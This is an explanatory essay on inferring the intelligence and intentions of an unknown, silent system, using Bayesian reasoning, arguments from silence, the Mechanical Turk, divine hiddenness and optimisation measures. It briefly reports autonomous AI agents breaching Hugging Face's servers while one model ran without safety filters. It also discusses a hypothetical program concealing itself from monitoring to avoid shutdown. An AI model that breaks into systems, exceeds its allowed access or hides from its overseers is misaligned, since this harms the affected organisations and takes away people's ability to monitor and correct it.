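# Judging whether an unknown AI that has not communicated is intelligent, benevolent or malevolent

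## The question and what counts as evidence

People sometimes have to judge a computer system by its effects alone. For example, a program may be changing prices in a market or moving files across a network, and the people who notice do not know who wrote it or what it is for. It has sent them no message, and they cannot inspect how it works. What would they need to observe to justify saying that it is intelligent, that it has goals, or that it means them well or ill? Philosophers have studied part of this question as the problem of other minds, and statisticians and AI researchers have studied other parts as problems of inferring a hidden cause from its effects.

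An early case is the Turk, a chess-playing machine that Wolfgang von Kempelen first exhibited in 1770. A human chess player sat inside the cabinet, but spectators in Europe and America argued for decades about whether clockwork chose the moves. A recent case is an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into the company's servers. The company's analysts had a log of more than 17,000 events but still did not know which AI model had driven the attack. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models were its own and that it had been testing them internally, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

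An invented case is easier to vary. In this one, engineers on a regional electricity grid discover an unidentified program, here called the grid program, that reroutes power by opening and closing the switches between lines. During a heat wave, lines that the engineers expected to overload stay within their limits. One night a hospital keeps its supply while a warehouse district goes dark. Nobody has claimed the program, and it has sent nothing that anyone recognises as a message.

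### Five claims that people run together

An engineer who says "there's an intelligence in the grid and it's looking after us" has made at least five claims: that the program is one system, that it is an AI, that it is intelligent, that it has goals, and that it wishes people well. Each can be true while the next is false, so evidence for one may not support the others, even though together they feel like a single discovery.

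The first claim to examine is that there is only one system. Two utilities might each run an old safety script, and the scripts might react to each other's switching in a way that looks from outside like a single plan. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) includes a definition of minimal agency that treats being distinct from the environment as a separate condition from initiating actions and having goals. Formal work tends to assume that the system has already been identified. *Agents and Devices* (2018) takes a clearly identified system as given in its method for computing the probability that something is an agent. *Extended Intelligence* (2022), which is about where to draw the bounds of an intelligent system, contains the admission "For better or worse, we presuppose the agent." Observers do get the number of agents wrong. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack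 surprised me*, recalls assuming at the start of her investigation that a few agents had escaped, perhaps offshoots of a single one. She and her colleagues found that about 700 separate agents had worked together on the attack.

A single system need not be an AI; it could be a thermostat or a person with a stolen password. Whether it is an AI depends on what is inside it. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) cites a standards document that defines an AI-based system as one with at least one component implementing AI. Intelligence, however, is something an observer can try to assess from outside, by watching behaviour. Intelligent behaviour doesn't show that a system contains AI, since the Turk played intelligent chess with no AI in it. Nor does an AI component make a system broadly intelligent, since a mail-sorting machine that reads postcodes with a neural network is useful only for postcodes.

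Intelligence here means the capacity to bring about chosen outcomes across varied circumstances. The definition is deliberately quiet about which outcomes, and about who does the choosing. Consider the optimisation software that grid planners use. A planner types in an objective, such as the fewest outages, and the software finds a switching plan that achieves it, for almost any weather and any set of broken lines. If the planner types in the *most* outages, the software finds that plan just as competently. The capacity is real, but the goal came from the planner. (One could reply that the software has the goal of solving whatever problem it receives. Whether that is a useful thing to say depends on what exactly "having a goal" means, which takes some formal machinery to pin down.)

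In this report, an agent is a system whose behaviour can be predicted better from a goal it pursues than from a rule linking inputs to outputs. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) uses a similar test, calling something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. In the paper's example, a driver who sees a pedestrian walk up to a crosswalk predicts much better by inferring that the pedestrian wants to cross than by working out where the leg movements will carry the body. On this view there is no sharp line between agents and other things, and the same robot can be an agent while it is working and a piece of metal once it is scrapped.

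A system can have goals without wishing anyone well or ill. A chess engine pursues checkmate better than any human player but has no attitude toward its opponent. A system is benevolent if it gives positive weight to the welfare of others for its own sake, malevolent if it gives that welfare negative weight, and indifferent if it gives it no weight. If the grid program keeps the hospital supplied only because blackouts there would bring inspectors who would remove the program, it is indifferent to the patients even though it protects them.

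It is also easy to confuse the maker's intentions with the system's. The Record reported that, after OpenAI's announcement, the chief executive of Hugging Face said he believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. He was judging the company, which leaves the question about the agents open. Korinek and Balwit draw a related distinction between a system that serves its operator's goals and one that takes account of everybody it affects. One of their examples is a recommendation model that maximises engagement, as its developer intended, and increases political polarisation.

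Consciousness is a further question, since on the account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) functional capacities can in principle exist without it.

### Unknown, silent and opaque

A system can be unknown, silent or opaque to an observer, and each can be true without the others. It is *unknown* if the observer does not know its maker, purpose and design. It is *silent* if the observer has recognised no message from it. It is *opaque* if the observer cannot read its internal workings, or can read but not interpret them.

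Whether a system communicates, whether its workings can be understood, and whether its origin and purpose are known are separate questions. A chatbot communicates, but even the engineers who trained it cannot fully explain how its billions of numbers produce a given sentence. An old thermostat is silent, but you can open it and watch a metal strip bend until it closes a contact. A short, readable program found with no author's name or stated purpose is unknown, but its workings can still be understood. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes a theorist in roughly this last situation, studying a robot that someone else designed for a purpose the theorist may not know. The theorist asks whether the robot can be consistently interpreted as pursuing a goal, and has to allow for several interpretations that all fit.

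Whether an AI is unknown, silent or opaque depends on the observer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were unknown to Hugging Face, while the company that had built the models was a few days away from announcing it. The grid program is the hard case because it is all three to every observer.

### Evidence as a ratio

The engineers now watch the grid program and see something. Whether it counts as evidence depends on a comparison. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is how probable it is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if a rival is true. Write I for the hypothesis that the grid program is intelligent, S for the hypothesis that it is a fixed script which somebody installed years ago and forgot, and E for the observation. Bayes' theorem then gives

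$$\frac{P(I\mid E)}{P(S\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid I)}{P(E\mid S)}\times\frac{P(I)}{P(S)}$$

In words: the odds after the observation are the likelihood ratio times the odds before it (the *prior* odds).

Suppose a storm brings down a line and the program reroutes power along a path the grid has never used. The engineers judge that an intelligent program would do this 60% of the time, and that a script would do it 20% of the time because some scripts happen to cover the case. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3. If they had put the odds of I against S at 1 to 9 before the storm (a 10% probability of I), the new odds are 3 to 9, or 1 to 3 (a 25% probability).

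Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 grids in this situation, 10 have an intelligent program, and 6 of those show the new route. The other 90 have a script, and 18 of those show it too. So 6 of the 24 grids with the new route have an intelligent program. The observation was decent evidence for intelligence, but a script is still three times as probable.

A second observation with a likelihood ratio of 3 would bring the odds to 1 to 1, but only if it is independent of the first under each hypothesis. If the line stays down and the program uses the same detour the next morning, the engineers learn very little, because a script that took the detour once would certainly take it again.

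The strength of evidence depends on the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses, not on how large those probabilities are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* gives an example in which one outcome is a thousand times more probable than another under both hypotheses. The two outcomes are equally strong evidence because the factor of a thousand cancels.

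People find it hard to accept that an improbable event is no evidence of intelligence when it is equally improbable without intelligence. Suppose that on the night of the blackout somebody photographs the one lit hospital in the dark city, and the picture goes round the world. The scene impresses people because it is so improbable. Perhaps one night in 5,000 would produce it if the program is intelligent. But nearly every script for running a grid puts hospitals first, so the scene is just as likely if the program is a script. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 9 after the photograph.

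Good performance can be uninformative for the same reason. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) describes agents whose only drive is to explore as wide a range of actions and states as they can. They can perform as well as agents that maximise a reward, though their behaviour is far more varied. An observer who records only the scores will struggle to tell the two kinds of agent apart, and would do better to record the paths they take.

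Edgar Allan Poe's essay on the Turk, in the Southern Literary Messenger in 1836, contains both good and bad reasoning of this kind. Poe noticed that the figure shook its head and rolled its eyes only when its next move was obvious. He argued that a builder who wanted to imitate thought would have put those gestures in the difficult positions, whereas a person hidden inside would be too busy then to work them. Here he properly compared how probable the timing was under each hypothesis. He also argued that a "pure machine" would always win, whereas the Turk sometimes lost. This assigns zero probability to a machine losing, so a single lost game refutes the machine hypothesis. Poe was right that the Turk hid a person, but chess programs have since lost many games. He needed the probability that a machine of unknown quality sometimes loses, and he had no way to estimate it.

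### Why the prior and the rivals come first

Two engineers can read the evidence correctly, agree that the likelihood ratio is 3, and still disagree about the grid program because they started with different odds. If one started at even odds, she now assigns a probability of 75%, while a colleague who started at 1 to 999 assigns about 0.3%.

Some statisticians, called likelihoodists, want scientists to report only the ratio and let readers supply their own priors. That policy doesn't really work for the grid program because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, likelihoodists accept a likelihood only when the hypothesis fixes its value. "The chance of heads is 0.65" does so, but "The chance of heads is greater than 0.65" does not, because it covers many different coins. "The program is intelligent" is much more like the second hypothesis, and "The program is benevolent" is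 even more so. An intelligent program might have studied this grid for years or arrived yesterday, and the engineers' figure of 60% already includes a guess about which is more likely.

Because the prior and the likelihoods depend partly on judgement anyway, it is useful to write them down before looking at the evidence. An engineer who settles on a prior after seeing the photograph will probably count the photograph twice, once in the prior and once in the likelihood ratio. An engineer who can revise the likelihoods afterwards can make any evidence fit a preferred conclusion. For example, they could call the program benevolent if it saved the hospital, and still call it benevolent if it cut the hospital off, by supposing that it had a longer plan.

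The list of rival hypotheses needs the same treatment, because a likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses on the list. The engineers compared an intelligent program with a script. Suppose a colleague points out that a person with a remote login could be doing the switching, and that the engineers should give this possibility 30 of the 90 percentage points they had given to the script. A person would find the new route about as often as an intelligent program would.

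| Hypothesis | Before | Probability of the new route | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent program | 10% | 60% | 16.7% |
| Person with a remote login | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| Fixed script | 60% | 20% | 33.3% |

The observation and its ratio of 3 against the script are the same, but the probability of the intelligent program now reaches only about 17% instead of 25%, and the leading explanation was missing from the first list. The engineers have better evidence than before that *something* intelligent is at work, since the first two rows together rise from 40% to 67%, but they have less reason than they thought to call it an AI.

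Poe's investigation of the Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, shows that the strength of evidence depends on which explanations are considered. In one experiment, the opponent made a move, waited for the small motion in the Turk's shoulder that always preceded a movement of its arm, and then took the move back. The arm stayed still, and the exhibitor could not have intervened because his back was turned. Poe concluded that somebody who could see the board was in control. The result is strong evidence against clockwork, but it can't distinguish a hidden person from a machine with a camera, an explanation nobody in 1836 could have considered.

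The question "is it benevolent or malevolent?" also offers only two answers and leaves out indifference. Even careful people can overlook possibilities. When Hugging Face admitted that it did not know which model was behind the attack, it named two possibilities: a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an unrestricted model that anyone can download. According to OpenAI, the models were neither. OpenAI was evaluating them internally and running one of them, an unreleased system, without its standard safety filters.

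## What silence does and does not show

The grid program has never sent the engineers a message. One engineer takes this as a sign that there is no mind behind the switching. Another thinks a mind that cared about the city would surely have contacted them by now. Both are using an *argument from silence*. They reason that if a hypothesis H were true, they would probably have heard from the program, and since they have not, H is probably false.

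Arguments from silence can be good. In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Silver Blaze", a racehorse disappears from its stable at night, and Sherlock Holmes notices that the stable's dog did not bark. The dog would have barked at a stranger and woken the stable lads, so the visitor was probably somebody it knew. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (2012) proposes judging such arguments by how much authority the arguer seems to have and how willing the audience is to accept the conclusion. Those factors may explain why people believe Holmes, but the evidence would be equally good if an unknown detective had presented it.

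### The conditions an argument from silence needs

Historians argue from silence when a source fails to mention an event. In "The Argument from Silence" (2014), the philosopher Timothy McGrew gave three questions for testing such arguments. If the event happened, how likely is it that the author noticed it? If he noticed it, how likely is it that he recorded it? If he recorded it, how likely is it that the record survived and that historians know of it? *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (Milstead 2018) sets out and extends these questions. Multiplying the three probabilities gives roughly *m*, the probability that we would have heard if H were true.

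Suppose the odds on H start even, and that silence is certain if H is false. Then

$$P(H\mid \text{silence})=\frac{1-m}{(1-m)+1}$$

If a message has a probability of 0.02 under H, silence lowers the probability of H from 50% to 49.5%. If a message has a probability of 0.9 under H, silence lowers it from 50% to about 9%. But the probability of a message is the product of McGrew's three answers, which shrinks quickly. Milstead points out that when each answer is 0.9, silence lowers the probability of H only from 50% to 21%, and when each is 0.67, it stays above 40%.

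An argument from silence is weaker when the information had to pass through more people or records. Milstead's main case is Walter Cassels, a Victorian critic of Christianity, who argued that the early bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. His evidence was that Eusebius, a later historian who had read Papias, never reports him mentioning them. The information had to get through two authors, so there are six probabilities to multiply. If each is 0.6, the silence raises the probability that Papias did not know these Gospels from 50% to only about 51%. Engineers who rely on a control-room log are in a similar position, because they would see a message only if the program sent it and the log kept it.

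If the grid program is intelligent, the engineers would have heard from it only if it could compose a message, had a channel to people, had a reason to use the channel, and produced something they recognised. Say these have probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, each assuming the ones before it. Multiplying them gives a 0.063 probability that the engineers would have heard from an intelligent program, so silence lowers the probability that it is intelligent from 50% to about 48%. The philosopher John Lange doubted that anyone could find such probabilities for a one-off event, and Milstead's answer is to try a reasonable range. If the engineers raise all four figures to 0.9, silence lowers the probability of intelligence from 50% to about 26%. Anyone who claims that silence is strong evidence against intelligence has to defend numbers like those, and it is hard to see how they could defend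 0.9 for having a reason to write to us without already knowing the program's goals.

The formula also assumes that silence is certain if H is false. Milstead thinks this is about right for historical narratives, but it may be quite wrong for software, which often sends an automatic alert when it acts. Suppose that half of all forgotten scripts would have emailed an operator by now. The probability of silence is then 0.5 if the program is a script and 0.937 (from the first set of figures) if it is intelligent. The likelihood ratio is about 1.9 in favour of intelligence, so silence *raises* the probability of H from 50% to 65%.

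### Five explanations of the same silence

The four figures above correspond to different explanations for silence, and concealment is a fifth. These explanations have very different consequences, so it helps to know what would distinguish them.

| Why there has been no message | What the engineers would expect to see |
|---|---|
| It cannot communicate | No reply on any channel, however easy or rewarding a reply would be |
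| It has no channel | Messages begin soon after the engineers open one |
| It has sent something they did not recognise | Some apparently meaningless output turns out to predict events elsewhere |
| It has no reason to | It replies once a reply would gain it something |
| It is concealing itself | Activity drops or traces disappear when monitoring increases |

The obvious experiment is to open a channel. The engineers could put a question in a settings file that the program already reads and writes. A reply would show that the program had lacked a channel, or at least an invitation. If nothing came back, they could make a reply worth its while by offering to reopen a line it keeps trying to use. Continued silence would then count against "no reason to", but it would do little to separate a program that cannot answer from one that is hiding, since a competent hider would ignore the offer too.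 (Concealment as a strategy needs separate treatment, because it affects every other kind of evidence as well.)

"No reason to" also covers cases with reasons on both sides. Madsen and Yousefi built a Bayesian network model of what people infer when someone fails to deny an unflattering claim. They suggest that silence often reflects a conflict between motives. The grid program might gain from asking for a repair and lose from revealing that it exists. Its silence would then show that the loss outweighed the gain, and the engineers would be wrong to infer that it had nothing to ask for.

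A related mistake is to treat silence as consent. Suppose the engineers write, "We will shut you down on Friday unless you object", and hear nothing. Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, criticises the view that silence in a conversation can generally be read as agreement, because that view idealises conversation and overlooks people who are not in a position to object. The engineers don't know whether the program can read the notice or could answer it safely.

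### Messages that look like noise

Could the program have been sending messages all along? There is a formal result that makes this less fanciful than it sounds. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s, measured the information in a source of messages by

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the sender transmits message *i*. With two possible messages, *S* is one bit if they are equally likely and about 0.47 bits if one of them has a probability of 90%. In general *S* is greatest when all the messages are equally likely. In English, a "u" after a "q" carries almost no information, because the reader could have guessed it, so an efficient code leaves it out. Once a code has removed everything predictable, the stream looks random to anyone who does not know the code.

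Lachmann, Newman and Moore (2004), in *The Physical Limits of Communication*, extended this to light and radio. They asked how a sender with a fixed amount of energy could transmit the most information. This is mathematically the same problem as finding the maximum entropy of a gas of photons, so the best transmission has the spectrum of black-body radiation, the glow of an ideal hot object. Looking harder for patterns doesn't help, because an optimal code has none that would give the message away.

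Lachmann and colleagues call this a thought experiment, and they derive the limit without showing how to reach it. The disguise also fails if the sender does not know where the receiver is, because the most efficient broadcast then has the spectrum of a black body in a one-dimensional world, which is easy to tell from the ordinary kind. The result applies to a sender who wants efficiency and a receiver who has the code. A sender trying to reach strangers would instead include as much repetition as possible. So efficient coding plausibly explains the grid program's silence mainly if its messages are for someone else, such as a copy of itself in another control room.

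The engineers also should not treat every irregularity as a message. Worn relays would make the timing of the switches vary randomly by a few milliseconds, so the likelihood ratio for that kind of variation is close to 1. A better test is whether the variations at one substation predict what the program does at another, after allowing for disturbances that reach both. If they do, they may well carry information, even if nobody can read it.

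### What judges concluded about silent machines

Alan Turing's imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, tests whether a judge can tell a machine from a person by exchanging text with them. Machines have occasionally gone silent during these tests. Warwick and Shah (2016) collected some examples in *Taking the Fifth Amendment in Turing's Imitation Game*, whose title refers to the American constitutional right not to testify against oneself. In each test, the judge had five minutes with two hidden parties and knew that one was human and the other a machine. The judge could mark each as human, machine or unsure.

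A chatbot called Cleverbot returned only blank lines in a test at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. The judge tried "silence is golden" and then "shhh", and marked it unsure. Judges at the University of Reading in 2008 marked a program called Brother Jerome unsure in four of its twelve tests. Warwick and Shah reproduce three of the conversations. The program is completely silent in one, and the other two contain a few stray phrases from it. The most accurate judge of the 2008 series correctly noted "test failed technical issues" about his conversation. Technical faults had kept both Cleverbot and Brother Jerome from replying.

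Turing had predicted that machines would one day play well enough to leave an average judge with no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification. Warwick and Shah treat this as a pass mark and count "unsure" as a failure to identify the machine. On that scoring Brother Jerome passed, with 33%, although it was among the weakest conversationalists at the event. As they note, one could pass this way with the computer removed altogether. They conclude that passing by silence cannot indicate thought, "otherwise we must necessarily agree that stones and rocks think", and that the test has a serious flaw. (One could also say that the flaw is in the scoring, since a judge who marks "unsure" has not been fooled by anything.)

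As far as Warwick and Shah know, no judge has ever marked a silent party as either human or machine. "Unsure" is the right answer when a judge has only the silence to go on, since a broken connection can silence either. But these judges also knew that exactly one of the two parties was a machine, so a judge who was 90% sure that the talkative party was the human should have been 90% sure that the silent one was the machine. The judge who met Cleverbot correctly identified the other party as human and still answered "unsure" about Cleverbot. The deduction is only as reliable as the judgement it starts from, and judges quite often mistake hidden humans for machines. The grid engineers can't make this deduction, because nobody has told them that exactly one of two parties is a machine.

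### Does thought require language?

A more ambitious argument says that silence matters because nothing can think without language. Its best-known source is Donald Davidson's essay "Thought and Talk" (1975). By thoughts Davidson meant attitudes such as believing that it will rain or wanting the door open. With some help from his later papers, the argument goes like this:

1. A creature that has thoughts must have beliefs.
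2. To have beliefs, it must have the concept of belief, because a believer has to understand that a belief can be false.
3. It can get that concept only by interpreting the speech of others, which lets it compare what they believe with what it believes itself.
4. So a creature that has thoughts must be an interpreter of speech.

Davidson also argued that behaviour without speech leaves the content of a belief undecided. Couto (2022) illustrates this in *Can There be Thought Without Words?* with a dog, Fido, who wags his tail when his owner, the President of the United States, comes home. The wagging fits both the belief that his owner is home and the belief that the President is in the White House, and Fido can't tell us which is right.

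Even if the argument works, it applies to the grid program only if the program has no language, and silence is poor evidence of that. A prisoner who refuses to talk still understands the questions, and Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, observes that Davidson would have credited a silent person with thoughts. The argument also concerns only beliefs and other attitudes, so it leaves open whether something without them could be intelligent in the sense of bringing about chosen outcomes across varied circumstances.

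The reply from research on animals and children challenges premises 2 and 3. Roskies asks what "the concept of belief" means. If it means a full understanding that other people can hold false beliefs, premise 2 is hard to accept, because three-year-olds talk and seem to believe plenty of things but usually fail the standard test of that understanding. If it means something weaker, such as a grasp that the world can differ from how one takes it to be, premise 3 looks doubtful, because an animal might have that much without speech. Roskies concludes that the evidence counts against one premise or another on every consistent reading, and that the premises are all true only if the meaning shifts partway through, which makes the argument invalid. But she also mentions unpublished work by the psychologist Susan Carey, who questions how to interpret some of the experiments.

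Couto thinks this kind of reply misunderstands Davidson's aim. On her reading, he never denied that animals think, only that we could confirm it. (He did describe part of "Thought and Talk" as "not an argument, but a proposal".) Young vervet monkeys, for example, give the wrong alarm calls, older monkeys seem to correct them, and the young ones improve. To many people, the young monkeys seem to learn that they were mistaken, but Couto answers that observers can't tell whether they recognise an error or merely change their habits. We may say that a monkey "believes" there is an eagle because this helps us predict its behaviour, and we might describe a heat-seeking missile the same way, but a successful prediction doesn't show that the monkey has a belief.

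This standard of evidence seems too strict. Roskies compares the case with a rash, which is evidence of Lyme disease even though some patients have no rash and many rashes have other causes. If flexible, sensible behaviour is more probable from something with beliefs than from something without them, then it is evidence of beliefs to that extent, with or without speech. Couto's point still holds in the narrower case where two hypotheses predict all the same behaviour. Their likelihood ratio is then 1, and watching for longer won't help to tell which is true.

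### Would a benevolent mind have made itself known?

The second engineer's argument, that a program which meant well would have got in touch, has a close relative in the philosophy of religion. There the silence is God's. J. L. Schellenberg began the modern debate with a book in 1993, and Schellenberg (2008), in *What Divine Hiddenness Reveals*, gives the argument in seven steps:

1. If there is a perfectly loving God, then anyone who is capable of a relationship with God, and has not freely shut God out, can have that relationship just by trying.
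2. Nobody can do this without believing that God exists.
3. So if there is a perfectly loving God, all of these people believe that God exists.
4. Some of them do not believe it.
5. So there is no perfectly loving God.
6. If God exists, God is perfectly loving.
7. So God does not exist.

Schellenberg supports step 4 with examples. Some people lose their faith against their will, after honest study, and whole cultures have lived and died without the idea of such a God. The argument depends most on step 1, which he defends by considering what love involves. A loving parent may step back for a while, but will never do anything that puts the relationship out of the child's reach, and wants the relationship for its own sake as well as for the good it does.

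The most common reply is that God might have good reasons for staying hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hiddenness of God* lists many possible reasons, such as that an obvious God might undermine people's moral freedom, or that some people might come to believe out of fear of punishment. Schellenberg answers that a relationship with God would be the greatest good a person could have, so it would be odd to sacrifice it for a lesser one. He adds that God could withdraw *within* a relationship, so that believers feel God's absence without doubting that God exists. Some critics respond that God may have reasons we could not think of, and that someone who can't tell whether such reasons exist should not accept step 1.

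Only part of this argument carries over to the grid program. Step 2 more or less does, since people can't knowingly deal with a program they don't know about. Step 4 does too, because at least some of the engineers would welcome a message. Step 1 is much weaker, because a benevolent program gives positive weight to people's welfare but need not want a relationship with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar doubt about God, whose love might be more like a benevolent surgeon's for a patient than a mother's for her child. Schellenberg's God is also all-powerful and so able to make contact, whereas the program may have no channel. The program also has a reason to hide that doesn't apply to God. The engineers might switch it off, which would leave people worse off if it is preventing blackouts.

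An appeal to *unknown* reasons is riskier because it would excuse a blackout at the hospital as easily as the silence, and then no observation could count against benevolence. We can adapt a partial check from the debate about why God permits suffering. If God had reasons that sufferers could not understand, one might still expect some clear assurance that the reasons existed. Likewise, a program that had to keep its plans secret could perhaps have sent one line to say that it was there and meant no harm. Its failure to do so is some evidence against its benevolence, but only if announcing itself was safe.

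The pattern of a silence can be more informative than the silence itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Hiddenness Argument against God's Existence* describes an argument by the philosopher Stephen Maitzen, who points out that about 95% of people in Saudi Arabia believe in a God and at most 5% in Thailand do. If God hid from people for reasons that depended on their individual characters, that would not explain why the hiding follows national borders, but culture and history easily explain it. Similarly, if the grid program answered operators at one utility and ignored those at the next, anyone who attributed its silence to good intentions would have to explain the difference. Two separate scripts, only one of which has an alert function, would easily explain it.

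If the silence has no such pattern, the engineers have to go back to estimating probabilities. Suppose they start by considering a benevolent, a malevolent and an indifferent program equally likely, and guess that these would have sent a recognisable message by now with probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.02 respectively. (The malevolent one might have sent a threat.) Silence then lowers the probability of benevolence from 33% to 27%, and raises that of malevolence to 35% and indifference to 38%. If they had guessed 0.9 for the benevolent program, the probability of benevolence would fall to 5%. But to justify that guess, they would need reasons to think that the program can write, has a channel, and expects people to benefit from hearing from it.

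## Recognising intelligence without conversation

The engineers can learn little from the grid program's silence, so they have to look at what it does to the grid. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI researcher and essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes one way to recognise intelligence by its effects. He imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He also can't predict the chess champion Garry Kasparov's moves, but he expects Kasparov to win.

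A passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport can predict where they will end up more easily than which turns they will take, because the friend chooses the turns in order to get there. We often predict an outcome by working through the steps that lead to it, but the passenger doesn't need to. His prediction would be the same if the friend lived across town, even though every turn might be different. He only has to believe that the friend wants to get him to the airport and knows the city well enough to do so.

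### Falling water and tossed coins

Many things without intelligence also take unpredictable steps to a predictable end. Readers of the essay gave the example of a pinball, which bounces off the bumpers in ways nobody can calculate but still drops into the hole at the bottom. Water running down a rough hillside behaves similarly. Nobody can predict a single coin toss, but 10,000 tosses will produce between 4,850 and 5,150 heads about 99.7% of the time.

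One reply was that water never flows uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, contains a simple example of giving up a small reward to get a larger one later. On each turn, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next turn and earns sixteen times the reward for resting on that turn. All rewards halve from one turn to the next, so if a rest on the second turn is worth 1, resting twice earns 3, while climbing and then sliding earns 16. An agent that looks two turns ahead will therefore climb, while one that looks only one turn ahead will stay at the bottom.

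Detours aren't quite enough evidence of intelligence, because water in a siphon climbs over the rim of a tank before it runs out lower down. It also helps to block the route and see whether the system finds another. A driver will take a different road to the airport if the usual one is closed, but the siphon's water stays in the tank if someone pinches the tube. Coins fail this test too. If someone turns the first 1,000 of the 10,000 coins to heads by hand, the other 9,000 will still average 4,500 heads, bringing the total to 5,500 instead of the usual 5,000.

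A thermostat is a harder case, and one reader thought it showed that there was nothing strange about the drive to the airport. Nobody can say when the heating will switch on tomorrow, but the room will be at 20°C. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer and the room stays warm. The thermostat really does overcome an obstacle, but only obstacles of one kind. If someone holds a candle under its sensor, the heating stays off and the room goes cold. It therefore has very little of the capacity to bring about outcomes *across varied circumstances*. (Whether it has a goal at all is a separate question, about how to tell an agent from a mechanism.)

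The engineers can look for both signs. Their records might show that the program cut power to a few streets for ten minutes on a mild Sunday, which let a hot transformer cool, and that the transformer survived a heavy load on Monday. A single cut like this could be an accident or a fixed habit, so they should check whether the program skips it when Monday will be mild. When it is safe, they could also lock a switch the program often uses and see whether it gets the same result another way.

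### Measuring the size of the target

How surprising does an outcome have to be? Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, suggested counting how many possible outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved, by the system's own ranking:

$$\text{optimisation power in bits}=\log_2\frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number ranked at least as high as the one achieved}}$$

If only 1 outcome in 1,024 ranks at least as high as the one achieved, the optimisation power is 10 bits. Each further bit halves the fraction of outcomes that rank that high. When some outcomes are more likely than others without any optimisation, the calculation uses their probabilities instead of counting each outcome equally.

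If the grid program controls ten switches, each open or closed, there are 1,024 possible settings. A storm brings down several lines, and the program picks the only setting that keeps everyone's power on. That choice counts as 10 bits, or 8 bits if four settings would have worked equally well.

These figures assume that the program ranks settings by how few people lose power. If its only goal is to supply the hospital, and half of the settings do that, the same choice shows 1 bit. If its goal is to cut power to as many people as possible, it has chosen the worst setting and shows 0 bits. And anyone who assumes that its goal was exactly the setting it chose can credit any choice with 10 bits, even a random one.

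Yudkowsky raises this problem himself, asking how we know that a mind didn't want the exact random-looking string produced by 30 coin flips. He answers that an observer must use some of the evidence to establish that there is an optimiser, some to work out what it wants, and some to work out how powerful it is. The assumption is worth making only if it then accounts for more bits than it used up. "It wanted exactly this setting" takes 10 bits to specify and accounts for 10 bits, so nothing is gained. "It wants as few people as possible to lose power" might take 20 bits to pick out from the other things a program could want. If the program then finds the single best setting in 20 storms that each do different damage, the assumption accounts for 200 bits, 180 more than it took to specify.

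That calculation compares the program with a random choice, but power grids aren't run at random. If an ordinary script would have found the best setting in half of the storms, each success counts as only 1 bit when measured against the script. The successes are also unlikely to be independent, since a script that can handle one fallen line can probably handle the next. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review, considers several ways to measure optimisation and also starts by assuming a set of preferences and a default distribution of outcomes. The engineers have to use their judgement to choose both the preferences and the distribution.

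The number of bits alone does not show whether an outcome is evidence for an optimiser, because that depends on the likelihood ratio of the outcome that actually occurred. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that if we know any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence *against* an optimiser, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries.

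The bits also don't measure difficulty. Another reader compared two tasks that each require ten million binary digits. In one, all the digits must be the same, and in the other they must form a music file of a pleasant song. Only two strings solve the first task, all ones and all zeros, so it scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings make a pleasant song, so the song scores lower, even though it seems much harder to produce. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people see the solution at once, and that it would be harder than the song for something that could only guess and check. That seems right, but it means a very short program can get a high score.

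### A score across every environment

Yudkowsky did not equate intelligence with the number of bits in one area. He defined it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and Legg and Hutter's work gives a precise version of a similar idea. After comparing definitions by psychologists, they settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

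$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, described by its policy. After any history of observations, rewards and actions, the policy gives the probability of each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
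- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted total over all environments.

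Two environments with complexities of 3 and 10 bits have weights of 1/8 and 1/1,024. Across these two, a specialist that earns the full reward in the complex one and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001. A generalist that earns half the reward in the simple one and nothing in the complex one scores 0.0625, or 64 times as much. For this reason Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess, has very low universal intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* ranks it below a basic learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed.

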